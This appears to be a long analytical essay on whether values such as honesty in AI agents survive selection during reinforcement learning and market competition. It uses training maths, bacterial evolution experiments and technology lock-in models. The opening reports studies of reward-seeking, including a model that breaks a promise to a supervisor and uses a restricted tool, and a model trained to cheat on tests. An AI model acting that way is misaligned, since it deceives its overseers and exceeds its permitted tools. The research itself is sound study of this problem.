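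In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also generally increased during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

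The method seems to measure what the researchers intended. When they applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to cheat on tests, the model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5 shifted far less. It also reports that in a second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, the late copy again responded much more strongly to the documents than the early one.

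In December, the LessWrong writer vigji tried the same method on copies of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). OpenAI's training may have been longer or more varied, which would fit Apollo's toy model, or the trend may be peculiar to o3. Together, the two results show that reward-seeking can increase greatly during reinforcement learning but does not always do so. Olmo 3 did make more remarks about being tested after further training, so a model can apparently become more aware of tests without becoming more reward-seeking.

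### What the grader does to a value

On average, selection doesn't change a value that neither lowers reward nor is correlated with it, though chance and the model's starting habits still can. Geodesic proves that when two behaviours tie for the highest reward and a worse one is also available, the more common of the two keeps growing relative to the other. This happens because the model tries it more often, and each trial that earns more than the average reward reinforces it. So honesty could decline relative to an equally rewarded alternative simply because it started out less common.

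Training makes a value more common when it correlates with higher reward. If an agent writes letters, and careful letters are both more honest and more successful, training for success will also make the agent more honest. But the correlation depends on the tasks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts settings in which people judge an agent's actions with sandboxes that always reward doing the task. In such a sandbox, an agent loses reward whenever it refuses to act, even if a person would have approved of the refusal.

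Selection can also stop because the model succeeds at nearly all its tasks. When all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, none is above average and the group has no effect on the update. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports that such ties became more common during training in every setting it tested. If the agent settles 99% of claims, about 92% of groups of eight consist entirely of successes. Selection against a value that slightly lowers the success rate is then much weaker than one would expect from the total number of updates.

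A penalty for long answers breaks these ties, because the tokens a model spends acting on a value now directly lower its score. The claims agent described earlier uses 50,000 tokens per claim and spends 50 of them checking its letters. If the grader deducts 0.1 points per 50,000 tokens, the check lowers the score by 0.0001 points. When some letters in a group succeed and others fail, this deduction is tiny compared with the group's standard deviation of about 0.46 points. At an effective rate of 0.1 per standardised point, the check would take about 210,000 updates to fall from 50% to 1%.

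When every letter succeeds, only length affects the reward. Suppose the letters' lengths vary by about 5,000 tokens for reasons other than the check, which gives rewards a standard deviation of 0.01 points. GRPO divides by this much smaller number, so the check disappears in about 4,600 updates, nearly fifty times as fast. If the check were the only difference between the letters, and half of them included it, the standardised gap would be two points however small the deduction was, so any deduction would be enough to eliminate the check.

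Developers can protect a value by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a standard penalty of strength *β*, the model does best when

odds of honesty = original odds × e^(−*c*/*β*)

If honesty starts at 50% and *β* is 0.02, training that runs until it settles leaves honesty at 49% if honesty lowers reward by 0.001, 38% if it lowers reward by 0.01, and 0.7% if it lowers reward by 0.1. The penalty therefore preserves a behaviour indefinitely if the reward it loses is well below *β*. Huang, Xu and Li prove that no fixed penalty prevents one strategy from taking over if its reward advantage is large enough compared with the penalty.

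Soubki and colleagues suggest deducting reward for the unwanted trait itself. If a misleading letter scores an extra 0.01 points and the grader deducts 0.05 whenever it catches one, honest letters get more reward on average as long as the grader catches more than a fifth of the misleading ones. But this also favours misleading letters that the grader can't recognise, so the measured rate of misleading letters may fall faster than the true rate.

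### Updates and years

Training can put a value through many more rounds of selection than competition between firms can. If a firm's growth falls 1% short of its rival's each year, its share of their combined market would take about 460 years to fall from 50% to 1%, ignoring luck. In the worked example, honesty lowers success by one percentage point, which creates a handicap of 0.1% per update. The same fall would take 4,600 updates, or 32 days if each update takes ten minutes. Even a run of 600 updates, as long as Zhong's, would lower the honest share from 50% to 35%, while ten years of competition would lower the slower-growing firm's share from 50% to 47.5%.

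Market competition and training also reward different things. A firm can lose customers because its agent misleads people, but those customers do not affect a training run unless the grader accounts for their complaints. A firm that trains its agent for success on claims may remove the agent's honesty in a month, even if no rival has gained a customer.

Unlike an industry, a developer can undo a change in a model's behaviour by going back to an earlier saved copy. It has to notice the change first, but this is much easier than noticing the difference in success that caused it. Detecting a one-point difference in success takes about 33,000 questions per agent, whereas a fall in the honest share from 50% to 35% would show up in about 170 letters from each copy. Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend checking for unwanted traits throughout training as well as at the end.

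## Whether there are enough rounds before conditions change

A training run can contain thousands of updates, but even the busiest AI laboratories release only about a dozen major models a year. Outside training, there may therefore be too few rounds of competition to eliminate a small cost before the cost changes.

The odds rule gives the number of rounds. A value that 99% of competitors hold has odds of 99 to 1, and one that 1% hold has odds of 1 to 99, so selection has to divide the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801. Each round multiplies them by 1 − *s*, which gives

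rounds needed = ln(9,801) / −ln(1 − *s*) ≈ 9.19 / *s*

Ignoring luck, the costly type falls from 99% of the population to 1% in 87 rounds if the cost is 10%, 914 if it is 1%, and about 9,190 if it is 0.1%. It stays in the majority for the first half of that time, so a value with a 1% cost could look secure for 450 rounds while its share steadily fell.

### Waiting for a lean competitor

These figures assume that lean competitors already make up 1% of the population. If everyone starts out honest, somebody has to drop the value first, and that newcomer could still die out by chance while it is rare. *A tug-of-war between driver and passenger mutations in cancer* (2014) models growing tumours. In its model, advantageous variants that survive this early stage appear at a rate of about *μ* × *N* × *s* per round, where *N* is the population size and *μ* is the chance that any one member produces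 an advantageous variant.

Suppose there are 10,000 honest agents, each with a one in 100,000 chance per round of losing its honesty, and honesty costs 1%. A lean agent, meaning one without honesty, appears about every ten rounds, but only about one in a hundred establishes itself, so the wait is about 1,000 rounds. Growing from a single agent to 1% of the population takes another 460 rounds. The whole process takes about 2,400 rounds, compared with 914 if lean agents start at 1% of the population. If honesty costs 0.1%, it takes about 24,000.

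In a market of five laboratories, how long honesty lasts depends almost entirely on how often a laboratory drops it. If each laboratory drops honesty once in 20 years on average, one of the five does so about every four years. About one in five of the laboratories that drop it takes over the market, whether honesty costs 1% or nothing, so the wait is about 20 years either way. If an engineer deletes an honesty check on purpose, there is no wait.

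### How many rounds there are

新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026. That is one every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Anthropic's interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second, or 14 a year. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more flagships over the same period, so the twelve developers together released about 58 a year.

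A release is a round of competition only if buyers compare the new model with the others, and buyers who are tired of comparing may skip several releases. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, describes a week in September when Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models. Executives had to spend a lot of time and money comparing the models' prices and abilities, and the head of one start-up complained of "model fatigue".

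Buyers still switch often. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a web application hosting company, that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. If customers leave at a steady rate, each switches about six times a year. But they may be leaving for a newer model regardless of the old one's values, and honesty persists if the newer model is honest too.

Further training can add rounds if a company tries several versions each time and keeps the best. Such chains seem to be short among published models. The IBM family on Hugging Face, for example, had reached only five generations. The table shows how long a value would take to fall from 99% to 1% at various speeds if each round carried the full cost. The last two rows are illustrations.

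| What counts as a round | Rounds a year | 10% cost | 1% cost | 0.1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's financial year | 1 | 87 years | 914 years | 9,190 years |
| A customer's switch to another model | 6 | 15 years | 150 years | 1,500 years |
| One laboratory's flagship release | 14 | 6 years | 65 years | 660 years |
| Any flagship release by the twelve developers | 58 | 18 months | 16 years | 160 years |
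| A nightly update | 365 | 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Hourly copying among agents | 8,760 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |

If rounds happen as often as releases, competition could remove a 10% cost within a few years, but a 1% cost would probably outlast the current generation of companies.

### What agents would need

A thousand rounds a year means one every nine hours. At that rate, software would have to compare agents and copy the better ones without waiting for a person, and operators would have to let inherited changes accumulate. AI is already taking over some of the work of building models. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

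Shorter rounds don't necessarily mean more selection. If an honest firm grows 8% a year and its rival grows 10%, checking their sizes every month divides the year into twelve rounds, each with a growth gap of about a sixth of a percentage point. The firms end the year the same sizes as they would have if checked only once.

Copying the best performers more often speeds up selection, but by less than the increase in rounds suggests. Suppose each agent handles 100 claims a day, and lean agents settle 70% of them while honest agents settle 69.3%. Every night the operator replaces the worst tenth of the agents with copies of the best tenth, which gives honest agents a handicap of about 5% a day. If the operator does this every hour instead, each comparison rests on about four claims, and the handicap is only about 1% an hour. Over a day, that adds up to nearly five times as much selection from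 24 times as many rounds. The effect of luck on which agents get copied also becomes about five times as large, so the lean agents win sooner but are no more likely to win.

Very short rounds also change what the agents compete on. A misleading letter may settle a claim today and bring a complaint next month. If the operator copies agents every hour, it counts the settlement but not the complaint, which makes honesty look like a bigger disadvantage than it is.

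### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists have watched selection act on small costs for tens of thousands of rounds. In February 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single genotype, in flasks where the sugar glucose limits growth. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The cells then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. Every 75 days (500 generations), the laboratory freezes a sample. Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* gives the total so far as 75,000 generations. At about 2,400 generations a year, these bacteria complete 914 rounds in under five months and 9,190 in less than four years.

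The ancestor could also feed on ribose, a sugar the flasks don't contain. All twelve populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations. Cooper (2000) investigated the cause in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* and found that mutants without the ribose genes grew 1–2% faster and arose at the unusually high rate of about one in 20,000 cells per generation.

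A large population with a steady supply of lean variants follows the standard equation in a talk at KITP, a physics institute in California. Leaving out luck, the lean share *f* changes each round by

*μ*(1 − *f*) + *s* × *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term is the supply of new variants and the second is the odds rule. A 1% faster growth rate is a gain of about 0.7% per doubling, so with the measured numbers, the cells that can use ribose should fall below 1% after roughly 740 to 1,370 generations. That fits what happened, though Cooper concluded that other mutations in the same cells also helped the mutants.

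Ribose was a favourable case for selection. Cooper tested the bacteria on 93 foods after 10,000 generations. Their diet had narrowed on average, but they had seldom lost a food completely. Ten thousand generations is enough to remove an ability that lowers fitness by 0.1% if mutants without it are common from the start. Some of the abilities may have lowered fitness by less than that, or not at all, and mutants lacking others may rarely have appeared. So even thousands of rounds in a constant environment may not remove every useless ability.

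### Large improvements that carry small costs

Cooper found that hitchhiking helped the loss of ribose genes spread. When a cell that has lost these genes also acquires a much more beneficial mutation, both changes spread together. Losing the genes was slightly useful in this case, but a slightly costly trait can spread in the same way.

Suppose an honest agent acquires an improvement that gives every agent without it a 10% handicap. A lean agent with that improvement would go from 1% of the population to 99% in 87 rounds. The honest agent takes 96 rounds because of its 1% cost. Nearly every agent is then honest, because the improvement happened to appear in an honest agent. If it had appeared in a lean agent, honesty would have nearly disappeared after 87 rounds, ten times as fast as its own cost could have removed it.

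If improvements like this occur at random, honesty's chance of spreading with each one is about equal to its current share. Selection can change that share between improvements, but a 0.1% cost barely changes it in a hundred rounds. So if a large improvement takes over every hundred rounds, costs well below 1% hardly affect the result, however many agents there are. Frequent sweeps raise the drift threshold much as a small population does.

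An improvement can outweigh only a limited number of costs. In the tumour model, cells that have accumulated enough slightly harmful passenger mutations lose much of the benefit of a new growth mutation. Similarly, a 10% improvement can outweigh several 1% costs but not a dozen.

AI models have had improvements of this kind. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements that still took coding agents from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Developers who adopted these models for their reliability also got whatever values the models had, at least until further training changed those values.

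### Improvements that block one another

Lean variants also have to compete with variants that have other improvements. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, defines clonal interference as the slower spread of useful mutations when lineages carrying different ones compete. A lean agent with a 1% advantage might reach 5% of the population and then lose to an honest agent that is 10% better at reading policies. Single-parent lineages have to acquire useful mutations one after the other, because they can't combine mutations from different parents as sexual species can.

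Interference becomes important once an improvement takes longer to spread than the next one takes to arrive. Spreading takes about ln(*N*)/*s* rounds and the wait is about 1/(*μNs*), so, for improvements of similar size, *s* cancels and the condition is

*μ* × *N* × ln(*N*) > 1

With 10,000 agents, interference starts when useful variants of any kind appear more often than about once every nine rounds. A large population of agents that constantly modify themselves would easily exceed that rate.

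*Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* reports that biologists tracked 42 mutations in one of Lenski's populations and saw lineages carrying several of them compete, with whole sets taking over at once. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also reports widespread interference between lineages in a constant environment. Three of Lenski's populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the rest, yet Cooper says useful mutations took over at a similar rate in all twelve.

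More variation can even slow adaptation. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) found in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* that modestly raised mutation rates sped up adaptation but some of the highest rates slowed it. Most random changes to a working cell are harmful, and the same is probably true of random changes to an agent.

Small costs are therefore most likely to survive while large improvements keep coming. Lenski's bacteria improved quickly for about 1,000 generations, and then their rate of improvement fell to almost a thirtieth of what it had been at the start. In the cohort model, fewer mutations take over together as a population approaches its optimum, until most spread singly and each one's success depends on its own effect. A value with a 1% cost may survive competition while AI models improve every month, but face much stronger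 selection when progress slows.

### Costs that change sign

So far the cost has been constant, but a change in conditions can turn it into a benefit. If the odds of honesty fall by 1% in each of nine rounds and rise by 9% in the tenth, they end at 0.99⁹ × 1.09, or 99.6%, of their starting value. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds would expect honesty to disappear.

Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing*, found that yeast cells in a constant environment gained an advantage by losing the signalling pathways that let them respond to change. When the researchers starved 18 strains that had lost these pathways, all died faster than normal yeast, so the pathways were a pure cost only while conditions stayed constant.

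*Alignment by Socialization* models an extreme case of changing conditions with copied AI agents. In 80% of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in 20% it rewards following a rule of conduct. Agents that choose the unrewarded action leave no copies. For a single agent, always doing the task is best, because it succeeds 80% of the time. But all copies in a generation face the same conditions, so a lineage that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%.

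The lineage that grows fastest splits its copies 80 to 20, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. A lineage that splits them 95 to 5 grows about 13% more slowly per generation. These results depend on the penalty being all-or-nothing and on every copy facing the same conditions. A firm that loses only some customers over a scandal faces a milder penalty, so its best split would be different.

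If conditions reverse, a value can recover only if someone still holds it. Otherwise, someone has to invent it again. In a population of 10,000 that starts evenly divided, a 1% cost reduces honesty to its last holder after about 920 rounds, so the reversal has to come before then. Bacteria can reverse an adaptation quickly. During four months of starvation, about 90% of surviving *E. coli* carried mutations in the same three genes, and *Adaptations accumulated under prolonged resource exhaustion are highly transient* (Avrani et al., 2020) describes such adaptations as short-lived.

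A costly trait might also survive if its cost is reduced. *The cost of evolved constitutive lac gene expression* follows bacteria that alternated between two sugars and carried a mutation that helped them on one and hurt them on the other. Further mutations removed the drawback, but only rarely. Engineers looking for a less costly way to keep an agent honest should succeed more often than random mutation does.

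### How efficiently selection learns

Each reversal also forces selection to start again, and a recent result sets a lower bound on what this requires. The information selection has accumulated can be measured by how far it has concentrated the population on the better type. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains that taking a type from a starting share *p* to the whole population requires −ln *p* units of information, called nats. For a type that starts at 1%, that is 4.6 nats.

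Kimura showed in 1961 that gaining this information reduces a population's growth. A population that starts with 1% lean members ends up a hundred times smaller than one that was lean from the beginning, a loss of 4.6 on a natural logarithmic scale. The total loss is the same whether the cost of the value is 10% or 0.1%, but a smaller cost spreads the loss over more rounds.

In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) found that Kimura's formula did not match their experiments with *E. coli*. They replaced his measure with regret, a term from machine learning theory, which compares the growth of an evolving lineage with that of a fixed mixture of types in the same sequence of environments. They proved that regret limits how much information selection can gain, even when conditions change arbitrarily or a type's success depends on how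 common it is. They also showed that in variable environments selection gains information more efficiently than comparable processes.

Even efficient selection can be slow. With a 1% cost, a population loses at most about 1% of its growth per round, so it needs at least 460 rounds to gain 4.6 nats of information. If the cost changes sign every hundred rounds, selection will spend most of its time reversing its recent changes.

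### Whether faster iteration helps

If a value is always a competitive disadvantage, faster iteration lets selection remove it sooner. Ten times as many rounds a year will remove it in a tenth of the time, as long as each round is as good a test as before.

If a trait's cost sometimes turns into an advantage, whether competition eliminates the trait depends on how many rounds pass between changes. Suppose honesty is a 1% disadvantage for a hundred rounds, then a 1% advantage for the next hundred, and so on. If honest agents start with half the market, their share falls to 27% and then recovers. If rounds and changes both become ten times as frequent, the share goes through the same swings in a tenth of the time. But if only the rounds speed up, honesty is a disadvantage for a thousand rounds in a row, and the honest share falls to one agent in 23,000. In a population of 10,000, honest agents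 would probably be gone before conditions improved.

Some conditions change faster as AI speeds up. The release of a new flagship model is a round of competition, but it can also change what customers ask for and how much a rival gains by lying. So although the time between releases fell from 73 days to 19, the number of rounds between changes in conditions may not have risen. Lawsuits and new laws, however, take about as long as they did in 2023. If honesty is an advantage mainly because of them, faster copying means many more rounds of selection before they take effect, and in those rounds honesty is only a disadvantage.

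## How increasing returns protect a costly incumbent

In most of the calculations so far, a costly product's handicap stayed the same however many customers it had. But some products get better or cheaper as more people use them. If a costly product of this kind has a large enough lead, it can be the better buy despite its cost, and competition then helps it spread.

### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983) modeled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the best-known version of the model in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one of two technologies and keeps it. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other. All of them also get more out of a technology if more people have already adopted it, perhaps because its makers have learned from earlier customers.

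Suppose the buyers are insurers choosing between the honest claims agent and its lean rival. Half prefer the honest agent's interface and half prefer the lean agent's, and their preferred interface is worth $2 a job to them. Each customer an agent already has makes that agent worth another 10 cents a job to the next customer. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates Arthur's model with the same numbers, though not in dollars. Honesty adds $1 to the price of a $100 job.

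At first, each insurer buys the agent whose interface it likes, so the honest agent's lead rises or falls by one customer at random. Once that lead is above 30, it is worth more than $3 a job, which exceeds the $2 value of a preferred interface plus the honest agent's $1 extra cost. From then on, every newcomer buys the honest agent, and each sale increases its lead. Arthur calls this point lock-in. The lean agent reaches it with a lead of just over 10 customers, because it also has the lower price.

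In this example, lock-in takes about 300 sales on average, and the honest agent wins about 25% of the time. If honesty cost 10 cents, the honest agent would win about 47.5% of the time, and at $2 it would win less than 1% of the time. The cost of honesty may matter less than which interface is more popular. If 55% of insurers liked the lean agent's interface, the honest agent would win less than 2% of the time even if honesty cost nothing.

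The honest agent has a chance because insurers have different preferences. Arthur also considered buyers who all have the same preferences. The first buyer picks the better technology, which makes it even better for the second, and the other technology never makes a sale. If the two claims agents are otherwise equal at the start and all insurers have the same preferences, a cost of one cent is enough to eliminate the honest one.

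### The largest cost a lead can carry

For a given lead, the largest cost at which every newcomer still buys the honest agent is

largest cost = gain per customer × lead − value of the preferred interface

The table applies this to the example. The last column shows the cost at which the honest agent would lose even the insurers who like its interface.

| Honest agent's lead | Wins every newcomer if honesty costs less than | Wins those who like its interface if honesty costs less than |
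|---|---|---|
| 0 customers | – | $2 |
| 21 customers | $0.10 | $4.10 |
| 30 customers | $1 | $5 |
| 50 customers | $3 | $7 |
| 120 customers | $10 | $14 |

A lead of 120 customers can therefore offset a 10% cost, which would be decisive in many of the earlier examples. The protection grows with every sale, as long as each new customer adds another 10 cents.

That assumption may well fail, because the thousandth customer to report a fault usually reports one the firm has already fixed. Arthur notes that if the gains level off, both technologies can survive. Suppose the gains stop growing at 40 customers. An honest agent with 100 customers then has an advantage of only $1 a job over a rival with 30, and none over a rival with 40.

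A rival can also overcome a lead by offering discounts. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who criticised Arthur's model, argued that the owner of a better product could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Suppose the honest agent is 50 customers ahead, honesty costs $1 a claim, and each new customer brings 10,000 claims. The lean firm would have to offer discounts starting at just over $6 a claim and falling to almost nothing as it caught up. Winning the next 60 customers, which would lock in its own lead, would cost it about $1.8 million in discounts. A well-funded firm could afford that, though the honest firm could respond with discounts of its own.

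### When early luck sets the shares

Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates increasing returns with a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls and puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. In a market, this is like each new customer copying a randomly chosen existing one.

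If the urn starts with one honest ball and one lean ball, the honest share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The first few draws have most of the influence. The second ball drawn can move the share by up to 17 percentage points, while the thousandth can move it by at most a tenth of a point. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share is usually within about 11 points of 50%. In Arthur's model, by contrast, once one technology has a large enough lead, every newcomer chooses it, so its share approaches 100%.

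A small cost has very little effect in the urn. Suppose that when the two agents have equal shares, the honest one wins 99 new customers for every 100 that the lean one wins. Ignoring chance, the honest agent's share falls only from 50% to 47.7% as the market grows from 100 customers to a million. If it wins 90 for every 100 instead, its share falls to 28%. Existing customers never choose again, so the market has to grow about 2.7-fold to produce as much selection as one round under the odds rule.

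### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known evidence for lock-in is the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard. By David's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop the metal typebars of an 1870s machine from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the problem, and some had more sensible keyboards, but when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. David argued that this feedback locked in the wrong keyboard, even though the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

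His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong layout came partly from US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in the 1930s, which suggested that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, it showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and it cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6%. Wikipedia's *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a controlled study for the US General Services Administration in which retrained typists needed 100 hours to regain their old speed and then did no better than colleagues who had practised on QWERTY.

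Later work partly supports each side. Puffert accepts that switching wouldn't be worth the cost, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing teachers. He also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that the layout was no accident, because it was close to the best possible for Sholes's machine. In a book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay doubt that QWERTY should serve as the model case of an inferior standard.

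Liebowitz and Margolis were mainly asking whether the market had failed. The more relevant question for the survival of a costly value is whether switching costs can let a product keep a disadvantage for a long time, and the two sides disagree about that less than they seem to. If Dvorak is 5% faster, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining needs about 2,000 hours of typing to recover that time. That could explain why a 5% disadvantage has lasted for decades.

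Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, argues that a keyboard layout with even a 2.3% advantage would normally win unless something blocked it. But factories with much larger disadvantages survive in industries without lock-in, so QWERTY's survival is only modest evidence of lock-in.

Puffert describes a much larger cost in the small coal wagons that British railways used until after the Second World War. One historian estimates that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the small wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of those wagons were gone. Another historian thinks the small wagons suited coal users and that the possible savings were smaller. If the 56% estimate is even roughly right, lock-in can protect a cost far above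 any drift threshold, though in this case regulations also helped protect it.

### Price and switching in the AI market

One way to test whether AI models have this kind of protection is to check whether new users choose the leading model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. New models gained users quickly, and their usage levelled off within weeks. Some mostly attracted new users, while others took users from rivals. Many apps used several models at once.

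*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work and added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. In Arthur's model, a leader that is far enough ahead keeps gaining share, so none of these leads was large enough for lock-in.

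Losing the lead didn't always mean losing customers. Two successful models from Google and xAI caused no immediate drop in the use of others, and Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnets. Apparently, many existing users stayed where they were while new users chose something else.

When a company selling access to a model raised its price by 1%, its usage fell by only slightly more than 1%. A slightly lower price therefore doesn't win every sale, even when the models are identical and OpenRouter can automatically send requests to a cheaper seller. The sellers do differ in speed and reliability. The estimate compares sellers of the same model from day to day, so it doesn't show how many customers a firm would lose to a different model or over several years.

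Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter usage stayed below half throughout 2025 and was about 25% in December. Buyers may be paying for privacy, support or abilities the tests don't measure. Preferences also varied by task, and no model led in every kind of work. By analogy, the preferred interface in the claims example may be worth far more than $2. Such strong preferences can protect a costly product without any lock-in, because some customers keep choosing it even when it is behind.

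### Five possible sources of increasing returns

Usage data is an obvious candidate for a source of increasing returns, because a firm with more customers sees more of its model's mistakes. But Anthropic's models were the most popular for programming on OpenRouter and still lost first place when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Rivals can also learn from a leader's model, and the leader's learning gives it little protection if it spreads to them. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones.

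Revenue could protect a leader by paying for the computing that trains its next model. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, which suggests that the closed-model market is difficult to enter. But first place kept moving between companies already in it. Money seems to protect a group of rich developers from outsiders, but it does little to protect a costly value if another developer in the group doesn't bear that cost. Some of these developers can also pay for computing with investors' money or profits from other businesses, so their computing depends less on revenue from customers.

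Integrations provide clearer protection. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the House committees it could switch away from most of its Chinese models, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Suppose such a replacement costs $500,000 in engineers' time, and the model costs $5 million a year to run. A rival that is 1% cheaper saves $50,000 a year, so switching takes ten years to pay for itself. With a 10% saving, it takes one year. An integration can therefore protect a 1% cost disadvantage until the firm rebuilds the system for some other reason.

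Habit is harder to identify, because usage figures look the same whether a firm sticks to one model out of habit or because it has compared the alternatives and likes that one best. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave one model over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

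Distribution probably matters more. During the study, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure, so a company that bought its AI there had little choice. Azure later added Anthropic's models, which shows how quickly such an advantage can shrink. OpenRouter offers nearly every model and makes switching easy, so the rapid turnover there may overstate how freely most firms switch. Neither dataset covers consumer apps such as ChatGPT, where already being on people's phones could be a stronger advantage.

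### American firms and Chinese models

The House report also suggests that American developers have only a weak hold on their customers. It found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and Airbnb used its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

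These firms could have used models from larger, better-known American companies, but they chose the newcomers for at least some of their work. If honesty made an American model 10% more expensive, its maker's early lead would probably not have kept this business. But the committees chose these firms as examples, and the firms may have added Chinese models without reducing their use of American ones.

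The committees fear that lock-in will come later. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone networks kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars. A model can also be easy to adopt but hard to remove once other systems depend on it.

Customisation also makes a costly value harder to protect. A firm that downloads an honest model can retrain it to be less honest and keep everything else it has built around the model. Lock-in would then keep the model popular even as firms made it less honest.

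### Either kind of value

Increasing returns protect a lean leader as well as an honest one. In the claims example with a $1 cost, the honest agent wins about 25% of the time if neither side has a head start. It wins half the time if it starts ten customers ahead, and less than 1% of the time if it starts ten behind. One early customer changes its chances by about 2.5 percentage points, the same as a 10-cent change in the cost of honesty.

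After lock-in, a difference of one customer or 10 cents no longer matters. If the lean agent is 120 customers ahead, the honest firm has to cut its price by more than $11 a job to win even the insurers who like its interface. Arthur warned governments that a small subsidy does nothing for a technology that has fallen behind, while a large one can drive out the leader.

Early conditions could matter even more if AI agents do the buying. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that such agents have more uniform tastes than people and can concentrate demand on a few products. If these buyers valued their preferred interface at only 50 cents a job, the lean agent would win every newcomer when both sellers started with equal numbers of customers, but an honest agent with a lead of 16 customers would win them all. That lead might not last, though, because an update to the buyers'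 models can substantially shift market shares.

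## When customers, partners and regulators pay for values

A large lead can protect an honest agent from a cheaper rival, but its honesty still costs money. If customers pay extra for the honesty, that disadvantage can disappear. Competition acts on the net cost, which in this case is

net cost = cost − (share of buyers who pay extra × the extra they pay)

Suppose honesty adds $1 to the cost of a $100 claims job, and a fifth of insurers will pay $3 more for it. The extra revenue averages 60 cents a job, so the net cost is 40 cents, or 0.4%. If more than a third of insurers will pay the extra $3, or if the willing fifth will pay more than $5 extra, the honest firm earns more per job than a rival without the added cost, and the odds rule gives it the advantage.

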